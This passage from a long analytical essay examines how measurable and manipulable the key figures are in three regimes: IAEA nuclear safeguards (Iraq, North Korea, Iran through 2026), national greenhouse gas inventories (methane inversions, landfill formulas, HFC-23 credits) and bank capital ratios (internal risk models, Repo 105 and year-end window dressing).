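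Closing the accounts more often reduces random error but cannot remove a constant bias. In one month the large plant would handle about 670 kg of plutonium, and 1 per cent of that is only 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error for the year is about 23 kg (6.7 multiplied by the square root of 12). But if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1 per cent too high every month, the errors add up to the full 80 kg.

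Accounting works better at enrichment plants. A plant that handles 20,000 kg of uranium-235 a year would have an expected error of 40 kg, about half a significant quantity of low enriched uranium.

### Seals, cameras and time limits

Accounting alone is too imprecise for the largest plants, and it cannot detect anything until the accounts are closed. The IAEA therefore tries to make sure that material it has measured stays in place. After checking a container, an inspector puts a seal with a unique pattern on it. Anyone who opens the container has to break the seal or leave marks on it. Some seals use a loop of optical fibre and keep an electronic record of each opening. Cameras and radiation detectors cover the periods when inspectors are away, and the IAEA authenticates the data to confirm that they came from its own equipment.

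Inspectors call the result *continuity of knowledge*. If the seal is intact and the recordings have no gaps, they can rely on last year's measurement without repeating it. If the seal is broken, they have to measure the material again, though the break doesn't prove theft, since a worker may have damaged the seal by accident.

The IAEA also has goals for detection time. Cochran lists them as one month for high enriched uranium and separated plutonium, three months for either material in used fuel, and one year for low enriched uranium. The agency can relax these goals for countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared material. In 2005 Cochran reported that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals require. Even so, the goals are much shorter than the time needed for the CFC-11 check, which took more than five years.

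### Environmental swipe samples

An inspector can also learn what a plant has handled by wiping its surfaces with an ultraclean cotton cloth. Uranium processing leaves particles behind, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Inspectors work in pairs so that only one touches the cloth. They may first wipe their own hands and clothes to show that they did not bring in particles from elsewhere.

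Analysing particles one by one can reveal highly enriched uranium that an average over the whole cloth would hide. Suppose a cloth picks up 99 particles enriched to 5 per cent and one of the same size enriched to 60 per cent. The average is about 5.6 per cent, which might seem harmless at a plant that makes reactor fuel. Particle analysis would reveal the one at 60 per cent, which does not match the plant's declared work.

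The physicist Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, judged that swipes, introduced in 1995, had dramatically improved confidence in the IAEA's ability to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium at declared plants. But a particle shows only that uranium of a certain enrichment was present, not how much the plant made.

The closest nuclear equivalent to NOAA's flasks would be sampling air, water and soil across a whole region. The IAEA may seek access for such sampling only after its board has approved the method and procedures and the agency has consulted the country concerned.

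### Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material where Iraq had reported it. After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a secret programme. Iraq's declared highly enriched fuel was still at Tuwaitha, but the secret programme had its own enrichment work, some of it in other buildings there.

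Iraq's accounts had been largely correct but far from complete. More accurate scales or a lower significant quantity would not have helped, because inspectors took no measurements in the buildings where Iraq did its undeclared work.

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to improve its checks for undeclared material. It could make some changes under its existing authority, but others needed new legal powers, which it set out in 1997 in the Model Additional Protocol. A country that adopts the protocol must report on its uranium mines and related work, such as making parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take swipe samples there. But countries can refuse the protocol, and the basic agreement gives inspectors less access.

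### North Korea in 1992

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors' samples contradicted this. Plutonium-241, an isotope in used fuel, slowly decays into another element, americium. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, but more then builds up at a known rate. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years, so about 4.7 per cent of it decays in the first year and about 9 per cent within two years. The amount of americium therefore shows how long ago the plutonium was separated.

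The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over a number of years, so its declaration was false. But they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium came to grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked to visit two sites it suspected of holding waste from the separations. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision a few months later, announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

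The measurement showed within months that North Korea's declaration was false, using evidence that the government could not alter. But North Korea could still refuse the next inspection, which might have shown how much plutonium it had.

### Particles at 83.7 per cent

In January 2023 IAEA inspectors took swipe samples at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran had declared that it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent. Iran attributed this to unintended fluctuations when it started or adjusted the equipment. The IAEA found no stockpile enriched above 60 per cent, and later that year it reported that it had no further questions at that stage.

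The dispute was over what the figure of 83.7 per cent meant, since nobody seriously contested the figure itself. Either a brief fluctuation in enrichment or a short deliberate test could leave particles enriched to that level. To judge which had happened, inspectors had to compare the swipe samples with operating records, the layout of the machines and the amount of uranium the plant had produced, which they could do because they still had access to the plant.

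### Iran since June 2025

Iran had reduced the IAEA's access before the war. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 deal. As a result, the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and reported that it could not restore this knowledge (IAEA, 2025). On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities.

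Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

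The figure of 440.9 kg is the IAEA's estimate of Iran's stockpile on 13 June 2025. It was well supported at the time, since inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and estimated only the remaining 8 kg. Press reports still give it as the stockpile's current size, but the IAEA reported in June 2026 that it could provide no information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

By November 2026, 17 months had passed without a check on such material, although the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks. According to the Associated Press, inspectors had not visited any Iranian facility except the Bushehr power plant since the June 2025 attacks. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks began, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports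 that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. In early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images could not show whether the vehicles were moving uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else. The IAEA asked to check the stock, and Iran replied that the site had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

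Returning inspectors could measure the enrichment of whatever they found as accurately as before, but finding out what was missing might be much harder. If they found 400 kg of the 60 per cent uranium, the missing 40.9 kg would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Laboratory tests on the 400 kg could not establish whether the rest was buried in a collapsed tunnel or was somewhere else.

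Iran says inspections cannot return to normal while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked for assurances that the IAEA's information will stay confidential. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but insists that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances. At the November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Whatever its legal obligations, a country has a strong reason to withhold inspection data if it expects the data to help its enemies choose targets.

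A metric can thus be very hard to fake and still depend on a system that a government can shut down. A refusal is visible and may lead to suspicion, sanctions or worse, but it does not show how much uranium the country has. No government could have stopped the CFC-11 measurements in the same way.

### Measurability, manipulability and consensus in nuclear safeguards

Inspectors need access to measure almost anything. When they have it, they can measure enrichment more precisely than almost any other quantity in an international agreement. They can also measure stocks well at small plants and wherever the material comes in countable items. Their accounts are much less reliable at large reprocessing plants, where an ordinary error can exceed several significant quantities.

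The figures for declared material under inspection are very hard to manipulate. The owner can lower the enrichment of a cylinder of uranium only by diluting it, and seals, cameras and swipe samples make false accounts risky. A government can much more easily leave material out of its declaration or keep inspectors away. It may also legally withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine fuel. It must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and promise not to use the material for weapons, but inspectors cannot apply their normal checks while the exemption lasts.

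Scientists almost all agree on how to measure uranium and plutonium, but they agree less on how much of either should cause alarm. The significant quantity has remained in use despite decades of criticism, partly because every country can use the same table, though many experts would choose lower values. The unresolved disputes over North Korea and Iran have mostly been about places inspectors could not enter, and closer agreement on the values would not have given inspectors access.

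## National greenhouse gas inventories

Governments calculate their countries' greenhouse gas emissions because nobody can measure the total, which comes from millions of chimneys, exhaust pipes, cattle and rubbish tips. The result, a *national greenhouse gas inventory*, is the main declaration in climate agreements. By contrast, an inspector who gets into an enrichment plant can measure the uranium inside.

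The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but it does not limit any country's emissions. Each country sets its own target and must legally report its emissions, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. The inventory total is therefore the closest thing the agreement has to a controlled quantity.

### Activity data and emission factors

For each source of emissions, officials multiply the amount of some activity by the emissions that each unit of it causes:

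*emissions = sum over sources of (activity × emission factor)*

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, publishes the guidelines and sorts the methods into three tiers. For coal, a Tier 1 estimate multiplies the tonnes burned by a default factor from the IPCC's tables. Tier 2 uses a factor specific to the country's own coal, and Tier 3 uses detailed models or data from individual power stations.

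Suppose a country burns 100 million tonnes of coal a year, and the default table says that each tonne contains 0.7 tonnes of carbon. A tonne of carbon becomes 44/12, or 3.67, tonnes of carbon dioxide:

*100 million × 0.7 × 3.67 = 257 million tonnes of carbon dioxide*

Chemists then test the coal and find only 0.5 tonnes of carbon in each tonne. The estimate falls by 29 per cent to 183 million tonnes, although actual emissions have not changed. If statisticians then discover that the country burned 10 per cent more coal than they thought, the estimate rises to 202 million tonnes.

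In 2015 a team led by Zhu Liu tested about 600 coal samples from China's largest mining areas and used records from more than 4,000 mines. The team found emission factors about 40 per cent below the IPCC defaults, but energy use about 10 per cent above the official statistics. Its estimate of China's emissions in 2013 was 14 per cent lower than those of other prominent inventories, a difference of about 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Also in 2015, new official statistics raised China's coal consumption for some earlier years by as much as 17 per cent.

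Better data justified both revisions, so neither was gaming. A constant error also does little harm to a target expressed as a percentage cut. If an emission factor is 20 per cent too high in both the base year and the target year, the percentage comes out right. Changing the method partway through the series can distort the percentage, so the IPCC guidelines tell countries to recalculate earlier years whenever they change a method.

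Default factors can also be badly wrong. The International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* reports that gas stoves in Latin America leaked 6 to 19 times as much methane as the IPCC factors imply.

### Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels

Carbon dioxide from fuel is the easiest part of an inventory to check. Coal, oil and gas cost money, so companies and tax offices keep track of them. An analyst can add a country's production to its imports, subtract exports and changes in stocks, and compare the result with the fuel use reported for power stations, factories and vehicles. Trading partners keep records of the same shipments.

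Published estimates of global CO2 emissions agree closely. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) compares five series for 2025. Four put the total between 38.0 and 38.5 billion tonnes, and the fifth puts it at 39.4 billion. The series agree less closely on particular sectors, with one putting India's road transport emissions 48 per cent below another's figure.

Many inventories start from the same government statistics, so close agreement between them is not an independent check. *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019-2025* (2026) acknowledges this about two of the inventories it compares. An error in China's coal figures could make several estimates wrong at once, as happened before 2015.

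Air samples exposed hidden production of CFC-11, but they are much less help with fossil carbon dioxide. Nature makes no CFC-11, whereas plants, soils and oceans constantly release and absorb huge amounts of carbon dioxide. Over a year the flows have to balance:

*fossil emissions + land-use emissions = growth in the air + ocean uptake + land uptake*

Suppose a country emits 1,000 million tonnes from fuel while its forests absorb 300 million. Measurements of the air show a net release of 700 million. If the government reports only 900 million tonnes from fuel, and researchers accept that figure, they will conclude that the forests absorbed 200 million, which is too low by the 100 million tonnes the government left out.

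Researchers usually accept the reported figure for fossil emissions. Deng, Ciais and colleagues (2025), in *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022*, subtracted a standard set of fossil emissions from every atmospheric estimate of carbon dioxide, which they describe as equivalent to assuming perfect knowledge of those emissions. *Designing a statistical procedure for monitoring global carbon dioxide emissions* (2019) proposes a test for misreporting that does not assume the emissions it is checking, because its estimates of ocean and land uptake do not depend on reported emissions. But the test uses total global emissions, so it could not identify which country had misreported.

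### Methane

Methane that leaks from a pipe is never sold, so there are no sales records to check. Atmospheric inversion, the method that traced CFC-11 to eastern China, is more useful. Researchers start from a map of expected emissions and adjust it until it fits what satellites or ground stations measured.

The Salata Institute's *Worldwide inference of national methane emissions by inversion of satellite observations* (2025), a Harvard research brief, describes the widest comparison so far of satellite data with national methane reports. James East and colleagues used satellite data for 2023 to estimate emissions for 161 countries. They put human-caused methane at 375 million tonnes, 15 per cent above the 326 million reported to the UN. Their estimates were 32 per cent above the reported figures for oil and gas and 24 per cent below them for coal. Their national estimates were more than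 50 per cent above the reported figure in 44 countries and at least 23 per cent below it in another quarter of countries.

The global excess is uncertain because the range of plausible totals, 299 to 392 million tonnes, includes the reported total. The 375 million tonne total also includes 24 million tonnes from hydroelectric reservoirs, which countries generally leave out of their reports.

For some countries, inversions disagree even about whether reported emissions are too high or too low. East and colleagues found American emissions well above the official figure, while Deng and colleagues, who combined several inversions for 2010–2020, found emissions about 10 per cent below it. For Venezuela, Deng and colleagues found that reported fossil methane in 2010 was about four times the satellite-based estimate, while East and colleagues found that emissions in 2023 exceeded the reported figure.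 The difference in years doesn't obviously explain this, because Venezuela's oil production had collapsed in between. Clouds make the country hard to observe from space.

The results also depend on the starting map. East and colleagues started from the countries' own reports, so where the satellite collected little usable data, as over Indonesia, their method returned a figure close to the reported one. Deng and colleagues also warn that inversions tend to stay near their starting estimates.

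The evidence is strongest where several methods differ from the reported figures in the same direction and by a large amount. Deng and colleagues found that fossil methane emissions from seven Persian Gulf countries were eight or nine times the reported amount. Occasional huge leaks, which most inventories omit, could explain part of the difference. The reports were also old and sparse. Oman had supplied figures only for 1994, and Iraq only for 1997.

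Satellite data suggest that China reported too much methane from coal. Its official figure is 21 million tonnes a year. The IEA estimates 22 million, and a study that assigned an emission factor to each mine found 21.4 million, but East and colleagues found only 14 million. Most of the difference comes from the Shanxi region. The lower figure is consistent with a shift in Chinese coal production towards surface mines, which release less methane. *Observed changes in China's methane emissions linked to policy drivers* estimated China's total human-caused methane emissions at 50 million tonnes a year, close to the 54 million that China had reported for 2014.

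A finer instrument could settle some of these disputes. MethaneSAT, a satellite that the Environmental Defense Fund launched in 2024, surveyed 45 regions that supply half of the world's onshore oil and gas. Overall, the emissions it measured were 50 per cent above the figures in two widely used inventories. They were three times the inventory figures in regions where gas made up at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30 per cent below them in regions that produced mostly oil. The satellite stopped communicating in June 2025, after about a year of measurements.

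### A choice of formulas for American landfills

Landfills in the United States are a clearer example of a reported number that improved without a change in actual emissions. Rotting waste generates methane, and many landfills capture some of it through wells. Operators of these landfills calculate their emissions in two ways and report the result they think is more accurate.

One formula estimates how much methane the buried waste generates as it decays, and subtracts what the wells capture. The other starts with the captured gas and assumes that it is a fixed share of the total, on average 72 per cent. The second formula goes wrong when the wells fail. In this example, which ignores the methane that soil bacteria destroy, a landfill generates 10,000 tonnes a year and half of its wells then stop working:

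| Tonnes of methane | All wells working | Half of the wells broken |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Captured | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| Actually escaping | 2,800 | 6,400 |
| Escaping, by the second formula | 2,800 | 1,400 |

Emissions more than double, and the reported figure halves.

*Satellite monitoring of annual US landfill methane emissions and trends* (Balasus, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) compared the emissions reported by four large landfills with satellite estimates for 2019–2023. All four had reported the second formula's lower result, and their emissions were on average six times what they reported. The satellite estimates matched the first formula at two of the landfills and were higher than either formula's result at the other two.

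The team chose those four landfills because they stood far from other sources of methane, so they may not be typical. But the national records show the same preference. Of the 789 landfills that were free to choose a formula in 2022 and reported a result consistent with one of the two, 570 used the second. The official inventory shows American landfill emissions falling by 19 per cent between 2005 and 2022, but Balasus and colleagues found that the fall came from operators increasingly choosing the second formula. If every landfill with a choice had used the first, the 2022 total would have been 6.7 million tonnes instead of 4.3 million, with no fall since 2005.

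That year was also the base year for the climate pledge the United States made in 2021, so the switch counted as progress towards it. Operators may have believed that the lower figure was right, and no one had to falsify an entry. Newer work supports the view that the reports understate emissions, though not everywhere. *Quantifying urban and landfill methane emissions in the United States* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found methane emissions from 12 urban areas to be 80 per cent above the official inventory, but those in Los Angeles and Cincinnati were about a third below it.

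### Forests and other managed land

Countries may subtract the carbon dioxide that their forests and soils absorb from their emissions, so they need a rule for which absorption counts as caused by humans. Scientists cannot tell whether a tree grew because a forester planted it or because the air contains more carbon dioxide than it used to. The IPCC guidelines therefore use *managed land* as a proxy. A country reports all emissions and absorption on that land, whatever the cause, and excludes the rest of its land.

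Unlike national inventories, most global models of land use include only the direct effects of human activity, such as clearing or replanting a forest, and treat the extra growth from higher carbon dioxide levels as natural. By that definition, land use released between 4 and 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2000–2020, while national inventories add up to a net absorption of about 2 billion. The gap of 6 to 7 billion tonnes is about a sixth of the world's fossil emissions, and it could exist even if every measurement were perfect. A country may therefore reach net zero in its own inventory and still be an emitter by a global model's definition.

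When Deng and colleagues applied the countries' definition of managed land to atmospheric data, the global gap between the atmospheric estimate and the national inventories closed. Both showed managed land absorbing about 1.9 billion tonnes a year. But the match depends on an adjustment for carbon that plants take up and rivers carry out to sea. Without it, the atmospheric estimate would be 4.8 billion tonnes.

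The figures for individual countries match less well. Russia reported that its land absorbed about 660 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2011–2020, but inversions based on ground stations suggest about 1,760 million. Canada reported that its managed land was roughly neutral, while the inversions show it absorbing close to 480 million tonnes a year. Canada treats forest fires as natural and leaves out both the fires and the regrowth that follows them. This may explain some of the difference.

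These estimates are too uncertain to show that any country's inventory is wrong by a particular amount. For Australia in 2019, the inversions based on ground stations ranged from 3.9 billion tonnes absorbed to 1.8 billion tonnes released. The results also change when the models change. *Comparing national greenhouse gas budgets reported in UNFCCC inventories against atmospheric inversions* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2022) found that the European Union's land absorbed more than its inventory showed. Three years later, estimates from a new set of models agreed with the inventory.

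Governments also decide which of their land counts as managed. A country could lower its reported total by reclassifying a growing forest as managed, without planting any trees.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the climate treaty that preceded the Paris Agreement, a project that reduced emissions could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The project could sell its credits to countries or companies, which could then cut their own emissions by less.

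Destroying HFC-23, the by-product of refrigerant manufacture that the Montreal Protocol now covers, was very profitable. A tonne of it counted as roughly 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying it earned roughly 12,000 credits. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destruction cost less than €1 per credit, and the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. At €24 per credit, a factory could spend under €12,000 to destroy a tonne of waste gas and receive about €288,000, so it could earn more by producing more waste.

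Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied four Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, both powerful greenhouse gases. All four increased their generation of waste gas to unprecedented levels once doing so earned more credits. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that one plant's rate of waste sulphur hexafluoride generation rose from 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent. *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (Physics Today, 2015) adds that at two or more plants the output of the main product did not rise to match.

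Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of its product and burns all its waste gas. It claims credit for destroying 20 tonnes of gas if its waste rate is 2 per cent, and 169 tonnes if the rate is 16.9 per cent. The air receives no waste gas either way, but the buyers of the extra credits can emit more. Inspectors could weigh every kilogram entering the incinerator and find nothing wrong, because the false assumption is that the plant would have made and released all that gas without the scheme.

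In 2011, three of the projects removed safeguards from their documents that had limited how much waste could earn credits, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Oversight was weak because host governments themselves approved 97 per cent of the credits in this part of the scheme. Russia had little reason to be strict, since its industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet collapse that it could easily meet its own target. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that about three-quarters of the credits from this part of the scheme probably did not represent additional cuts, which may have allowed about 600 million tonnes of extra emissions.

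A separate part of the scheme, with international oversight, covered developing countries. There too, *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. However, the study reported by Carbon Pulse found that although some plants received too many credits because they had increased production while officials were setting their baselines, others received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out.

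Payments gave factories a reason to destroy HFC-23 and document it. Plants in developing countries filed 474 monitoring reports, according to *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The large gap between reported and observed HFC-23 emissions opened only after the payments ended.

### Reporting and review under the Paris Agreement

Before the Paris rules took effect, rich countries filed detailed inventories every year, with a lag of about 18 months. Developing countries reported less often and in less detail. By February 2023, China and India had each reported only five estimates of the carbon their land absorbs. Under the Paris Agreement, all countries are supposed to submit a *biennial transparency report* that includes an inventory in a common format, with some flexibility for developing countries that need it.

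Technical experts from other countries then review the reports. They can check calculations, question an emission factor, point out missing sources and recommend improvements. The Paris Agreement requires them to work in a "non-intrusive, non-punitive" way, and they may not judge whether a country's target is adequate. They also cannot visit a site such as a coal mine uninvited to measure its emissions. Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol could replace a rich country's faulty estimate with a more cautious one when checking compliance, but Paris reviewers have no such power.

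Countries also do not have to compare their inventories with atmospheric measurements, as Deng and colleagues note. The IPCC guidelines encourage the comparison, and Switzerland, Britain, New Zealand and Australia make it. A reviewer can therefore find that a country followed the guidelines even when satellite measurements indicate twice the reported methane.

The first transparency reports were due by the end of 2024. Fewer than half of the parties met the deadline, though others reported later. The poorest countries and small island states may choose when to report. The second round is due by the end of 2026. Anyone can see that a late report leaves the record incomplete, but the agreement sets no penalty for lateness.

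### Measurability, manipulability and consensus in greenhouse gas inventories

Outsiders can estimate a country's fossil carbon dioxide emissions quickly and cheaply, usually to within several per cent, provided the country reports its fuel statistics honestly. For methane, the error is often tens of per cent and sometimes much more. For land, the uncertainty can be larger than the country's emissions from all other sources. An inventory adds these quantities into a single total, which doesn't show that some are much less certain than others.

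A government would find it hard to hide a large coal industry from its trading partners. It could much more easily lower its reported total by keeping an outdated methane emission factor, letting companies choose between formulas, or extending the boundary of managed land. All three can be legal, and experts may defend each in good faith, which makes gaming hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. None of the studies comparing inventories with atmospheric measurements shows that a government deliberately falsified its figures, and some of the largest errors made a country look worse.

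Experts from rival countries agree on the arithmetic and, broadly, on how much each gas warms the planet. They have also agreed on common guidelines, so countries calculate their numbers in similar ways, but the numbers aren't necessarily right. The managed-land rule gave governments a workable answer to a question that scientists could not settle by measurement, but it left a gap of billions of tonnes between the inventories and the global models.

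## Bank capital ratios

With a supervisor's approval, large banks can build their own models of how risky their loans are. The results help determine how much capital the banks need under the Basel rules, which countries put into their own law. This gives banks more freedom than American landfill operators, who may choose between two formulas for their methane emissions.

A bank's equity is the value of its assets minus its debts. If a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95, its equity is 5, and it can lose 5 before it is unable to repay everyone. Because governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, the owners do not bear the full cost of a failure, and they tend to prefer less equity than the public would want. The controlled quantity is a ratio with a lower limit:

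*capital ratio = equity ÷ risk-weighted assets*

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, set the minimum at 8 per cent and gave each type of asset a fixed *risk weight*. The weight was zero for cash, 50 per cent for home loans and 100 per cent for loans to companies. (Regulators also accept some other kinds of capital besides equity, and now require extra buffers. The examples here leave both out.)

| Asset | Amount | Standard weight | Weighted amount | After a model change |
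|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 25 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Home loans | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Company loans | 25 | 100% | 25 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | | 50 | 40 |

With equity of 5 and risk-weighted assets of 50, this bank has a capital ratio of 10 per cent.

Under fixed risk weights, a loan to a shaky company required no more capital than a loan to a sound one and earned more interest, so banks had a reason to choose the riskier borrower. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula from the Basel Committee turns that estimate into a risk weight. In the more advanced version, banks also estimate how much they would lose in a default. The argument for using banks' own estimates is that a bank knows its borrowers better than a supervisor does.

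Suppose the bank in the table gets approval for a model that lowers the average weight on its company loans from 100 to 60 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets fall to 40 and its capital ratio rises to 12.5 per cent, although its loans and equity have not changed. Its minimum required equity falls from 4 to 3.2, so it could pay the difference to shareholders or use it to support more lending. Its *leverage ratio*, which is equity divided by unweighted total assets, stays at 5 per cent.

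This is gaming only if the borrowers are riskier than the lower weight implies, because the rule was meant to give safer borrowers lower weights.

### Estimates that determined capital

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a way to tell the two apart. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 large ones adopted models. Those banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. They also estimated default probabilities for the loans they had not yet moved, but those estimates did not affect their capital.

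The same company often borrowed from two of these banks, and its loan might be in an approved portfolio at one and a waiting portfolio at the other. Both banks were estimating the same thing for the same company in the same year, but the estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower where it determined capital.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. In every year from 2008 to 2012, borrowers in the approved portfolios defaulted more often than the banks had estimated, while the estimates for the other loans were about right or slightly too high. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the approved portfolios, an increase of 76 per cent. The banks also charged an average of 8.8 per cent interest on those loans, compared with 7.9 per cent on the others, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

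Behn and colleagues say they are not alleging outright fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not drop noticeably when the loans moved to the new system, and the underestimation was worse for loans made just after the reform than for those made just before it. This looks like Goodhart's law, because supervisors had approved the models partly on their performance in years when a low estimate saved the bank no capital.

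Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries between 2004 and 2010. After a bank received approval for its models, its risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9 per cent of total assets. In the example, that would take them from 50 to 47.1 and raise the capital ratio from 10 to 10.6 per cent. The committee intended some decline, since it had set the new formula to require slightly less capital on average. But the decline was larger at banks that were short of capital, and in countries where supervision was weak or supervisors had many such banks to oversee. Better risk measurement would not obviously produce that pattern.

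In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and federal regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The default estimates of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change risk-weighted assets on a typical loan by a third.

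I doubt that optimism alone explains the link between banks' capital and their estimates. It would be an innocent explanation, since an optimistic bank will both hold less capital and think better of its borrowers. But the link remained when Plosser and Santos controlled for each bank's lasting habits, and it was stronger for privately owned borrowers, about whom outsiders know less.

More recent evidence is more favourable to the models. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates with outcomes for European banks' loans to small and medium-sized firms from 2017 to 2024. On average, the estimated default rate was 1.5 times the actual one. About 3 per cent of lending was in rating grades where the estimates were too low, or 16.7 per cent by a stricter test that treats defaults as independent of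 one another. Correcting these low estimates would lower the banks' overall capital ratio by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points.

This does not refute the German study, which covered different loans and harder years. Banks are supposed to estimate a long-run average, so their figures should exceed actual defaults in good times. An average across banks also does not show that some banks' estimates were only about half the actual default rate. Still, the share of lending with low estimates has been shrinking, and Casellina and colleagues think better data and larger safety margins are the likely reason.

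### One portfolio and many answers

Banks also use models for the securities they trade. A common measure is *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1 per cent of the time. Regulators give many banks the same imaginary portfolio to see how much their models differ.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes an exercise in which 17 banks calculated capital requirements for the same portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was 24 to 30 per cent of the mean. Standardising the length of past data and two other choices removed about a third of the variation in value at risk. The rest came from differences in how the banks reconstructed what the portfolio would have gained or lost in the past.

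Supervisors also caused some of the disagreement, because they multiply the modelled figure by a safety factor that they choose. In an earlier exercise with 15 banks, the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the variation to those factors. The committee wants some variety in models, because banks that all used the same one could make the same mistake at the same time.

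The answers have since converged. The European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks and measures spread as the difference between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum. The spread for value at risk was 14 per cent, down from 27 per cent in 2021. A spread of 14 per cent means, for example, that the middle half of the banks gave answers between 86 and 114. The spread was about 21 per cent for a rough measure of the resulting capital requirement.

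These exercises can identify a bank whose answers are unlike other banks', but not a bias that all banks share. If every bank cut its answer by a fifth, the EBA's measure of spread would not change.

### Smaller balance sheets at reporting dates

The investment bank Lehman Brothers improved its reported figures without using a risk model. Banks often borrow for a few days through a *repo*, in which they hand over securities for cash and promise to buy them back. Because this is in effect a loan, the securities normally stay on the bank's balance sheet. In a transaction it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, and it used the larger margin to justify recording a sale.

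Lehman then used the cash to pay off other debts, which reduced its assets and debts just before the end of a quarter. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed again to buy the securities back. It had $38.6 billion of these transactions outstanding at the end of its 2007 financial year and $50.4 billion two quarters later, and never disclosed them to investors. It went bankrupt in September 2008.

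If the bank in the example did this with securities worth 10, its reported assets would fall from 100 to 90 and its leverage ratio would rise from 5 to 5.6 per cent. The ratio's simplicity does not prevent this. Lehman wanted to improve its published leverage because investors and rating agencies were watching it.

Banks can also temporarily shrink their balance sheets without mislabelling anything. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, report that euro area repo volumes fall by 25 per cent in the days before year-end and by 12.5 per cent before other quarter-ends, and take more than ten days to recover after year-end. For 22 large banks, the total exposure that counts towards the leverage ratio was up to €1.1 trillion, or 5.9 per cent, lower at year-end than a quarter earlier. Data on individual transactions show that banks cut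 back deliberately, although lower customer demand at that time of year may also contribute.

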